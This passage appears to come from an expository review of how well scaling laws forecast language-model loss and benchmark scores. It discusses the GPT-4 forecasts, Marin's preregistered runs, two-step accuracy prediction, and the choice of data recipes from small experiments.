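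The fixed-budget method is also biased. If b_N and b_D differ, the loss curve is lopsided, so the minimum of a fitted parabola lies to one side of the true minimum. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied the method to noise-free losses generated from DeepMind's formula. The method recovered p exactly but shifted every estimate of the best size by about 4% when the models ranged from a sixteenth of the best size to 16 times it.

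The method can do worse on real experiments, partly because the runs are often not centred on the valley. On the runs published for Meta's Llama 3, it overestimated the best number of tokens for the largest model by about 60%, wasting 6.5% of that model's compute. On DeepMind's data, the waste at Chinchilla's budget was 37.9%, which fell to 12.5% after Czech and colleagues filtered out problematic runs. They measured this waste against a directly fitted formula, so the percentages are only as reliable as that formula.

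The formula is also in some doubt. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted it to 80% of the recovered DeepMind runs and tested it on the rest. More flexible statistical methods predicted the held-out runs better. But those runs were a random sample, so the test doesn't show which method better forecasts larger models.

Finding the best constants would not settle the matter either. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, re-examined four sets of runs, including the recovered DeepMind data. The standard fitting procedure ended with a total penalty 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. They looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as the standard fit and extrapolated the resulting curves to 300 times the largest run's compute. Depending on the dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.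 Better optimization would narrow these ranges but might not close them. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the lowest penalty still differed by a factor of 75.

Constants fitted to one set of runs can also mislead when researchers apply them to another. In a 2023 study of training on repeated text, Muennighoff and colleagues used a base formula fitted to DeepMind's runs on C4, a public web dataset. Their own runs also used C4, but with a different tokenizer, preprocessing and training code. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that refitting the base formula to 29 of their runs, all without repetition, reversed the study's advice, from favouring smaller models and more passes through the data to favouring larger models and fewer passes.

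## OpenAI's advance forecast of GPT-4's loss

DeepMind forecast which of two models would do better, and many different constants would have given the same answer. Forecasting the loss itself is harder. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's loss, made from models with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It also describes a forecast of how often GPT-4 would write working programs.

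A run of GPT-4's size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI developed training methods intended to behave predictably at every scale. The loss forecast tested both those methods and the scaling law. A final loss well above the forecast would have suggested a problem with the large run.

### The loss forecast

OpenAI trained the smaller models with the same methods as GPT-4 and fitted

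loss = a C^(-b) + floor

to their final losses. (The technical report has L(C) = aC^b + c, so its b is negative.) The team made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results from it. OpenAI later reported that the curve had predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy". It published a graph of the match, but not the constants or a figure for the error.

The graph shows compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so GPT-4 is at C = 1 and its forecast loss is a + floor. The small models all lie at 0.0001 or below. Epoch AI's re-fit of DeepMind's formula gives a rough idea of how much the loss could fall across that gap. With the best split between parameters and data, its excess loss (the part above the floor) falls roughly as C^(-0.18), so 10,000 times the compute removes about four fifths of the excess. An error of 0.01 in the exponent would change the predicted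 excess by about 10%. If the excess were a tenth of the total loss, the forecast would be off by 1%.

### Why the test text was OpenAI's own code

The forecast concerns loss on code from OpenAI's internal codebase, which was not in the training set. OpenAI called the codebase a convenient and large set of code tokens. OpenAI forecast loss first because it tends to be less noisy than other measures across different amounts of compute.

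Keeping the test text out of the training data is especially important in a long extrapolation. A model trained on much of the public internet has probably seen many public test texts, and larger models can memorise more of them. Memorisation could then lower the large model's loss on such a text below what the small models' curve implies, without making it better at predicting new text. Private code avoids most of this problem, though a company's code may include passages copied from public libraries.

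Code from one company is a narrow sample of text, so a good forecast on it doesn't establish that the method would work as well on news articles or novels. The fitted floor may also reflect differences between this code and the training data, as in Henighan and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar mathematics problems. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement.

### Forecasting how often programs work

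A loss on code doesn't reveal whether a model can write a program that runs correctly. For the second forecast, OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with tests that check each answer. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using only information available before it began and models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. The formula was

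average of −log(pass rate) = a C^(-b),

with the average taken over a group of problems. OpenAI presented this as an approximate pattern in its measurements, not as something it had derived.

Averaging is useful because a larger model sometimes does worse on an individual problem. The logarithm makes the pass rate behave more like a loss. Suppose a program works only if the model gets all 100 of its tokens right. If each token has a 97% chance of being right, the pass rate is 4.8%. At 99%, it is 37%. Minus the logarithm of the pass rate falls from 3.05 to 1.01, and the loss per token falls by the same factor, from 0.030 to 0.010. So if the loss follows a power law, minus the logarithm of the pass rate would too. This is only a rough justification, because real problems have many correct solutions.

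The logarithm of the pass rate is hard to estimate when the pass rate is very low. Suppose b is 0.2 and a model with 1/1,000 of the full compute solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. The formula then gives a pass rate of 31% for the full-size model, but only about 1 in 100,000 for a model with 1/100,000 of the full compute. Measuring that rate would take a huge number of attempts, and if none succeeded, the logarithm would be undefined. OpenAI therefore fitted the formula only to problems that every model used in the fit had solved at least once, given a large number of attempts.

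OpenAI also left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups of about 25, based on how well smaller models did on them. For each group, some small models then have measurable pass rates on most of the problems. Without sorting, the hardest problems would dominate the average negative log pass rate, since a pass rate of 90% contributes 0.1 and a pass rate of 0.1% contributes 6.9.

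### Where the HumanEval forecast missed

The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one that OpenAI plotted. They were almost as accurate for the other groups. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

OpenAI did not explain this miss. One possible cause is that the formula has no floor, so the predicted pass rate approaches 100% as compute grows. If a few problems have unclear instructions or faulty tests, even an excellent model will keep failing some attempts. The miss may also have been small in practical terms, because minus the logarithm of the pass rate is 2.5 times as large at 95% as at 98%.

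The sorting could also have contributed. Some problems may have been put in the easiest group because the small models did unusually well on them by chance. If OpenAI used the same measurements for the sorting and the fit, the curve for that group would have started from pass rates that were too high.

None of this is a forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval score, which was 67%. The score is the average pass rate, which can't be calculated from the average of the pass rates' logarithms. For example, two problems with pass rates of 90% and 0.1% have an average pass rate of 45%, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to 3%. The score also includes the 15 problems that the forecast left out. OpenAI wanted such forecasts to inform decisions about safety and deployment. The omission is serious for that purpose, because a new ability would appear first on problems that small models cannot solve.

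### A falling trend that reversed

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one such task, hindsight neglect, a model reads about a bet and its outcome and judges whether taking the bet was the right decision. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 is a bad one, even for someone who happens to win. Accuracy on this task had fallen as models grew, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend.

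A decreasing curve fitted to the earlier models' results would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4. OpenAI cited the task as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict, and did not report an advance forecast for it. The loss forecast was accurate but did not indicate that the trend would reverse. Tasks like this may be hard to predict partly because they are multiple-choice. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models assign to wrong answers.

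### What an advance forecast rules out

Researchers who fit a curve after a large run has finished already know the result when they choose the formula, the test text, the small runs to include and the way to count parameters. Even in good faith, they may favour choices that make the curve pass through the last point. Leaving the large runs out of the fit solves only part of the problem, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did this but had already seen those runs when they chose the shape of their formula.

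*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) ran this test more systematically, repeatedly forecasting the pass rate of Pythia-12B, a model trained with about 2.16 × 10^22 operations, from smaller and smaller models. The forecasts were useful only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast spanned a factor of 1,000. It may have reached further because OpenAI controlled its small runs better, or because OpenAI chose problems on which small models already had measurable pass rates.

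Training the large models after the fit is a stricter test. *Predict before you train* (2026) applied this test to models of particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The researchers fitted their law to 136 combinations of model size and compute, none above 3 × 10^18 operations, and then trained five more models, whose losses all lay on the fitted curves. For each combination in the fit, the team had tried several learning rates and random seeds and kept the lowest loss, so the curves describe well-tuned runs.

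OpenAI's loss forecast has the same advantage, and it extrapolated much further than Rosenfeld and colleagues' factor of about 128. But OpenAI announced the forecast and its success at the same time, so readers can't tell whether it also made forecasts for other test texts or earlier models that failed. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, training data and compute, and did not say how many small models it had trained.

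The result is therefore good evidence that a loss forecast can succeed across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, but poor evidence of how often such forecasts succeed. One reason to expect failures is the *(Mis)Fitting* survey, cited by Lourie and colleagues, which found that scaling-law estimates were hard to reproduce and that those from small models were unreliable. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions before future large runs began, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

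### Forecasts by an open project

Marin, a project run by the non-profit Open Athena, trains language models in public. For its big runs, the team posts a forecast and streams the training measurements live (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). Anyone can therefore see forecasts before their results, including forecasts that turn out to be wrong. The table gives the results of three runs.

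| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Gap between forecast and final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi model | 25 billion | 628 billion | 10^23 | within 0.2% |
| First large mixture of experts | 129 billion, 16 billion active | 1 trillion | about 10^23 | within 1% |
| Snowball | 67 billion, 2 billion active | 10 trillion | about 1.2 × 10^23 | within 1% |

In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only some of the network's parameters. These active parameters determine the compute, so the 129-billion-parameter model needs about as much compute per token as a dense model with 16 billion.

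Delphi is a series of models built for this kind of forecasting. Its compute budgets range from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations, according to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one of the smaller models. The forecast for the largest run used 300 times less compute than the run itself, according to Marin's *About Delphi*. The team set the learning rate by a fixed rule, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues had kept one rate for all sizes. Part of the rule lowers the rate in proportion to D^(-0.3), where D is the number of training tokens, so a run of 628 billion tokens gets about a fifth of the rate it would have at the reference length of 2.5 billion. Marin also used the series to forecast benchmark scores, in two steps.

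The difference between a forecast error of 0.2% and one of 1% is large when expressed in compute. By Epoch AI's re-fit of DeepMind's formula, a model trained with 10^23 operations needs about 11% more compute to lower its loss by 0.2%, and about 75% more to lower it by 1%. These figures are only a guide for Marin's models, which use different data and designs. Still, a 1% error could hide a substantial waste of compute, while the Delphi forecast was close enough to reveal one.

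*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) forecast a loss of 2.252 for the 129-billion-parameter run. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the final loss was within 1% of the forecast, or between 2.23 and 2.27. A summary published with Liang's post adds that the loss was lower than forecast, so it was probably between 2.23 and 2.25. Snowball's loss is not directly comparable because, as Dial notes, its training data included more code, which is easier to predict. The team also changed Snowball's data mixture and lengthened its context window during training, but the forecast still held to within 1%.

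Marin's largest run was a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, trained on 18 trillion tokens. The run used about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, 25 times as many as the largest Delphi run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's result on Paloma, a standard collection of texts for measuring loss. The forecast was based on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena called it a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during training.

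A lower bound is a weaker test than a forecast of a single value, since a result far better than predicted also counts as a success. In early September, about two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was in line with the predictions. Most of the planned decline in the learning rate was still to come, so the early agreement was limited evidence about the final loss. By the time training finished on 5 November 2026, the team had updated the data mixture and twice lengthened the context window, as Dial records. If the model does better than the forecast on Paloma, those changes or an error in the scaling law could explain the difference, and the final score alone cannot show which.

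## Forecasting benchmark scores from small models

Developers and users compare models mainly by benchmark scores, such as the number of exam questions answered correctly, and an accurate loss forecast is not enough to predict these scores. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast was an early attempt to predict them. Most later attempts have focused on multiple-choice benchmarks, whose scores are easy to measure but follow less regular curves than the loss.

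### Why a smooth loss can give an uneven score

Accuracy has limits that loss does not. On a test with four choices per question, random guessing scores about 25%, and models too small to beat guessing score about the same, whatever their loss. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, and mislabelled or ambiguous questions often keep it lower. Even if the loss falls steadily, accuracy therefore tends to stay flat, then rise, then flatten again.

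Multiple-choice accuracy also depends on the wrong answers. In the usual procedure, the model does not write anything. The test program looks up the probability that the model gives to each listed answer and takes the most probable one as its choice. Suppose the question is which planet is closest to the Sun, and four models of increasing size give these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

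| Model | Mercury | Venus | Earth | Mars | Loss on "Mercury" | Mercury's share of the four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 3.91 | 50% | right |
| Second | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.81 | 30% | wrong |
| Third | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.71 | 45% | wrong |
| Largest | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 90% | right |

The loss on the right answer, Mercury, falls by 1.10 nats from each model to the next, but the models' answers go from right to wrong and back to right. This is because the second model triples the smallest model's probability for Mercury but multiplies its probability for Venus by eight. Predicting whether a model will answer correctly therefore requires predicting its probability for Venus as well as for Mercury.

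*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* traced this calculation through five families of real models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, the researchers measured the rank correlation between training compute and score, which equals 1 if more compute always gives a higher score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right answer. Only about 40% did when the score was the right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed choices, and fewer still did when answers were simply marked right or wrong. Using the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, did not restore the high correlations.

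These correlations are for single questions. A benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of them, so many of the irregularities cancel out and overall accuracy can be easier to predict. The irregularities cancel less if many questions share the same kind of tempting wrong answer.

### Two steps from scale to score

A common method splits the forecast in two. The first step predicts the task loss, which is the model's loss on the benchmark's right answers, from compute, using the usual power law with a floor. The second step converts the task loss, L, into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

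accuracy = g + h / (1 + e^(k(L − m))).

Here g is the accuracy at very high loss, normally near the guessing level, and g + h is the accuracy at very low loss. The curve is halfway up when L = m, and k determines how steep it is.

The advantage of this method is that its first step can use models too small to beat guessing. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained a Mamba model, a non-transformer network, whose accuracy on ARC Challenge never rose above chance, but its loss on the right answers still followed a regular curve.

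The second step is more fragile. With g = 0.25, h = 0.7 and k = 5, an error of 0.02 nats in the task loss shifts the predicted accuracy by about 1.75 points near the midpoint and by almost nothing at either end of the curve. If all the small models score near the guessing level, their results barely constrain k, m or h.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the method at the Allen Institute for AI in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. Their "ladder" had models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained at four ratios from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. In the first step, they replaced the compute term with separate terms for N and D, as in the Chinchilla formula. They fitted this step only to finished runs, whose learning rates had fully decayed.

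The team forecast the scores of a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, and of one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. By the 6ND estimate, these runs used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder. The whole ladder used about 1% as much compute as the two large models. The forecast also extrapolated in tokens per parameter, since both large models had far more than any model in the ladder.

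On four of the eight benchmarks, the forecasts for both models were within 2 points of the actual accuracy. On the other four, which tended to have noisier scores, the average error was 6.9 points, nearly as large as Chinchilla's 7.6-point lead over Gopher on MMLU. Using fewer ladder models saved compute but tended to make the forecasts less accurate.

Meta attempted a much longer extrapolation for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast for ARC Challenge based on small models trained with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations. The full model used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest of these. Meta first fitted task loss as a linear function of compute, with no floor on the loss. The forecast was slightly too low, but Meta did not say by how much and presented only this one benchmark.

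The second step extrapolated less far because Meta also used its older Llama 2 models to fit the S-shaped curve. The largest of these had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. This took about 8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/45 of the number used to train the new model. A developer without an earlier generation of large models could not do this. But Meta had trained Llama 2 on a different mixture of data and with a different tokenizer, so the method assumed that a given task loss would correspond to the same accuracy in both generations.

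### Equal loss and equal ability

Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied a closely related assumption, that models with the same loss on general text will do equally well on benchmarks. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training), they found that the relation between the two losses usually follows

task loss = task floor + K (text loss − text floor)^q,

where K and q are fitted constants. Changing the training data shifted this curve substantially. Changing the architecture or tokenizer usually had a small effect, and changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings had almost none.

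The table gives some of their results for models with about 420 million parameters, after about 8 billion training tokens. C4 is filtered web text, FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational web pages, and the Pile here is a version without copyrighted documents. The text loss is averaged over five text collections, and the task loss over five benchmarks.

| Training data | Architecture | Text loss | Task loss | Task loss on MMLU |
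|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |

The two architectures have similar text and task losses when trained on the same data. Models trained on different data can have the same text loss but very different task losses, as with the two Llama models that have a text loss of 3.58. The Pile models have the lowest text loss but do much worse on the tasks than the FineWeb-Edu models. Most of that gap comes from MMLU. On HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, the Llama model trained on C4 has a slightly lower loss than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu.

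In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues call this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is the exponential of the loss). They rely on it to compare architectures by loss alone, with the data held fixed. Their claim that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities goes further than the evidence. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on right answers, not accuracy, so their results don't account for wrong answers, which can change a multiple-choice score. There may also be exceptions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical losses differed substantially on tasks.

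When two models are trained on different data, the one with the lower loss on general text may not do better on a benchmark. A developer who changes the data mixture should also check whether the old curve from loss to accuracy still holds. Meta's use of Llama 2 calls for caution for this reason, though the small error in the ARC Challenge forecast suggests that any shift in the curve did little harm there.

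The choice of text for measuring loss can change how training datasets compare. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag score. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better.

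### How many benchmarks scale predictably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho also re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. They looked for tasks on which performance was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as

performance = a e^(cL) + d,

where L is the loss on general text and a, c and d are fitted constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this description. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or improved abruptly.

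Lourie, Hu and Cho classified the shapes of the curves and did not measure how far predictions missed for larger models, so the 61% figure is not the share of forecasts that fail. Some tasks that improve abruptly may follow an S-shaped curve well, which the two-step method allows for. Such a curve is still hard to extrapolate when the small models are all on its lower, flat part, so the result is a serious concern for anyone who has only small models.

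The share of predictable tasks also depends on the experimental setup. Researchers tested ten of the tasks on a second set of models, and three showed clearly different patterns. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in the second set but changed direction in the first, where it had fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second set, probably because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecaster therefore has to check each benchmark with the models and test format that the forecast will use.

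### Alternatives to the two-step forecast

Three later methods change the basis of the forecast. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy directly from compute. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, train a network called NeuNeu to continue accuracy curves. Patel and colleagues replace the loss on general text with measurements of how well a model follows an expert's solution to a task.

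| Method | Runs used for fitting or training | Forecast distance | Average miss (points) | Baseline's average miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fit, Krajewski and colleagues | 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 operations | up to 6.7 times the largest compute in the fit | 1.5 | 4.7 for two steps with an S-shaped curve |
| NeuNeu, Hu and colleagues | 90 million to 1 billion parameters | from the first 20% of a new run to the rest of it | 1.99 | 3.56 for an S-shaped curve in loss |
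| Proxy metrics, Patel and colleagues | first 80,000 steps of one 7-billion-parameter run | about 18 times as many steps | 2.4 | 5.9 for loss, 5.5 for compute |

The misses in different rows are not comparable, because the benchmarks and forecast distances differ.

Krajewski and colleagues first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, then fit

−log(rescaled accuracy) = a C^(-b).

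This formula uses overall accuracy and so predicts the score itself, unlike OpenAI's similar formula for HumanEval. It can also produce an S-shaped curve without a second step. For a hypothetical test with four answer choices and b = 0.3, successive tenfold increases in compute could raise accuracy from 25% to 28%, 40%, 58%, 75% and 86%. The first two values are hard to distinguish from guessing, and Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above the guessing level.

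They argue that the two-step method does worse because errors in the predicted task loss carry over into the predicted accuracy. In another set of results in the same paper, the direct fit missed by an average of 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. Its largest miss was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Bhagia and colleagues had concluded that the two-step approach gave better forecasts, and they extrapolated much further. The direct method has done well over short extrapolations, but these results don't show that it would beat a ladder when extrapolating by a factor of 100.

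The direct fits also depend on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, the models did no better than chance on mathematics and programming, though the formula still fitted eight other benchmarks well. The fits cover only pretraining, so they leave out any gains from later reinforcement learning.

NeuNeu needs no formula for the shape of the curve. Hu and colleagues trained it on 144 public training runs, each with accuracy curves for 66 tasks. For a new run, it predicts later accuracies, with a range for each, from the accuracies measured so far, the compute between measurements, and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 tokens of text. The range meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%. The tests included models with up to 12 billion parameters and one that was not a pure transformer.

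Each method had an advantage in the comparison. Hu and colleagues gave the S-shaped curve the actual future loss, which a real forecaster would not know, but they had fitted the curve to other runs, and only NeuNeu could use the new run's early scores. On models from other families, with different training data, the S-shaped curve's errors were about four times as large as on repeats of familiar runs, as expected from the results on training data and loss. A version of NeuNeu that received only past accuracies achieved about 90% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from learning how accuracy curves usually continue. Because NeuNeu needs data from the first fifth of a run, it can help a developer stop a poor run early but not decide whether to start one.

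Patel and colleagues calculate their proxy metrics by running an expert's written solution through the model once and checking the model's prediction at every token. One metric measures how often the model's first choice matches the expert's next token, with more weight given to rare tokens. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict many steps of the solution, so the metrics can improve before accuracy does.

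For the 7-billion-parameter model, the proxy was the most accurate predictor on only five of ten benchmarks. It avoided most of the large errors, such as the loss-based curve's 9-point miss on HellaSwag, but missed by 6.9 points on OpenBookQA, a science test on which the compute-based curve was almost exact. The proxy curves only relate the proxy to accuracy, so a full forecast must also predict the proxy's future value. Patel and colleagues tested this prediction separately on six harder benchmarks, over about four times the compute, and found an average error of 3% of the proxies' range. All the pretraining forecasts concern a single model, so they do not show that curves from small models also apply to large ones.

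### Choosing the better of two recipes

A developer choosing between two training datasets may not need accurate score forecasts, as long as the forecasts rank the datasets correctly. Suppose the datasets would lead to scores of 50% and 52%. Forecasts of 45% and 47% are both 5 points too low but give the right ranking, while forecasts of 51.5% and 50.5% are each off by only 1.5 points but give the wrong one.

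In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small experiments lead to the right choice of training data. They trained 1,050 models on 25 data recipes, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. For every pair of recipes, they checked whether the small models' results predicted which recipe gave the largest models higher average accuracy on ten benchmarks.

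Ranking the recipes by the scores of models with 150 million parameters identified the better recipe in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of these small runs used about 2% as much compute as a full-size one, because compute grows with the square of model size at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. The team also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes, including the two-step method, but none was more accurate than the simple ranking for the same compute.

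One likely reason is that comparing two recipes at a single size cancels errors that affect both equally, whereas extrapolating each one separately adds a new fitting error for each. However, ranking at one size cannot reveal that two curves will cross later. The experiment's largest model had only 1 billion parameters, so it does not show how often curves would cross at the scale of a commercial model. Meta took more precautions when it chose the data for Llama 3. It used small models to predict a large model's performance on each candidate mixture, then trained a larger model on the chosen mixture and tested it on important benchmarks.

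The best measure for a small model may differ from the score the developer cares about. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for five of the ten benchmarks, the probability of the right answer led to better choices at small scale than accuracy. It also did better than measures that subtract or divide by the probability of wrong answers, which fits the finding that wrong answers weaken the link between compute and score. Probability-based measures made decisions more than 80% accurate on several benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, using 0.01% of the full-size compute.

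Patel and colleagues reached over 85% on the same 25 recipes with about 0.001% of the compute, but they picked the best of 80 metrics after seeing the results, so a metric chosen in advance might do worse. Their tests ranking 18 finished reasoning models from different families were stricter, because they chose the combination of metrics on four benchmarks and tested it on two others. The combination's rank correlation with actual accuracy averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. NeuNeu picked the better of two partly trained models 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve.

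No method can be expected to pick the better recipe in every pair. In *DataDecide*, when full-size runs were repeated with different random seeds, accuracy on most tasks had a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some recipes. When two recipes are closer than that, the winner may depend on chance, and choosing the wrong one loses little accuracy.

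## How small the test runs can be and how to fit them

A developer with a fixed budget for test runs can train a few fairly large models or many small ones. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted laws to hundreds of models that other teams had already trained, many with billions of parameters. Lourie and colleagues instead trained thousands of tiny models of their own, starting at 4 million parameters. Both studies were fairly optimistic about small runs, though an earlier survey had given reasons for doubt.

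### Forecasting models that already exist

Choshen and colleagues collected the losses of 485 models from more than 40 families, including Pythia, GPT-3 and Gopher. The models in a family share an architecture and training data and differ only in N and D. For each family, they set aside the largest model, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the others, and compared the forecast with that model's actual loss near the end of its training. They produced over 1,000 laws by varying which models, and which parts of their training, they included in the fit.

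Their best predictions were typically off by about 4% of the loss. They argue against expecting much better, because retraining the same model with a different random seed can change its loss by up to 3.5%. They also found no widely adopted design change with a reported benefit below 4%. In their view, even a 20% error can be acceptable when choosing between designs, since published comparisons report differences of 4% to 50%.

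The 20% figure is too generous. In examples Choshen and colleagues give, removing duplicates from Pythia's training data lowered the loss by about 5%, and using a different kind of data changed it by about 10%. Forecasts that are 20% off could not show which option was better in either case, unless the forecasts for both options erred in the same direction, which they note is possible. They also tested a naive forecast that the target model would do no better than the best small model. Its average error was 18%, so a scaling law with a 20% error is no more accurate than this naive forecast.

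An error of 4% is clearly smaller than the naive forecast's, but still large for planning a run. According to Epoch AI's re-fit of the Chinchilla formula, a model trained with 10^23 operations would need about 14 times as much compute to lower its loss by 4%, and no amount of compute would lower it by 20%. Marin's forecasts came within 1%, probably because Marin designed its small runs for forecasting. Published model families can be much less consistent. The losses of the two versions of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, from before and after a correction to the code, differ by 40%.

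### Which models and checkpoints to use

Many earlier studies used only the final loss of each run, because the learning rate has not fully decayed at earlier checkpoints. But Choshen and colleagues found that including checkpoints from throughout training made forecasts much more accurate. One likely reason is that models in a family are often trained on the same number of tokens. If the fit uses only their final losses, the data term is the same for every model and cannot be separated from the irreducible loss.

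Including the earliest checkpoints made the fits less accurate, because the loss can jump around at the start of training. For Pythia and OPT, a family of models with up to 175 billion parameters, leaving out checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens cut some errors from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. That cutoff is too high for some experiments. The longest runs that Lourie and colleagues used for fitting had only a little over a billion tokens, and the team instead left out the two shortest of its eight training lengths.

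Models closer in size to the target usually gave better forecasts, but the effect was weak. For GPT-3, Gopher and OPT, the four smallest models were enough to forecast with an error below 10%. Pythia's smallest models were useless for forecasting, but somewhat larger ones gave reliable forecasts for a model 34 times their size.

A single unlucky model could harm a forecast more than a lack of large models. For example, adding Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model made some forecasts worse. Choshen and colleagues tried to detect such models by leaving out each one in turn and checking how well the others predicted it, but in 58% of cases, removing the hardest model to predict harmed the final forecast more than removing any other. They advise training at least five models of different sizes instead of repeating one size with new seeds. Five is a rule of thumb, because the model families covered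 such different size ranges that the researchers could not combine them into one overall estimate.

### When to train part of the target

A developer can also start training the large model and extrapolate its own loss. Since N is fixed, only the data term has to be extrapolated, and differences between small and large models can't bias the forecast. Choshen and colleagues found that this can take up to 30% of the full run. The method therefore suits a developer who has already chosen a model and wants to know whether to finish training it. It is a poor way to choose between several designs, because each would need its own long partial run.

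The method that needed the least compute used one smaller model and borrowed the constants of the model term, a_N and b_N, from another model family. For OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter one to within 1%. The method did badly when the target model was many times larger than the smaller one. Forecasts for the largest OPT model were off by 37% when based on a model with 8.7 billion parameters, 25% with 13 billion and 15% with 30 billion.

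### A scaling law from 4 million parameters

Lourie and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, each about twice as large as the last. They fitted their laws to the four sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters, used the 67-million and 134-million sizes to choose between methods, and kept the 268-million size for the final test. The test model had 8 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit. It took about 64 times the compute, because all the models had the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The smallest models trained in under an hour on one GPU.

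At each size, the team drew random combinations of seven training settings, including the learning rate, the batch size and the length of the warm-up. They fitted the law to the lowest loss for each model size and training length. With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64 the law was clear but its forecasts were poor, and with 256 they became accurate. Using the team's full method, forecasts at 268 million parameters were typically off by about 0.0045 bits per character.

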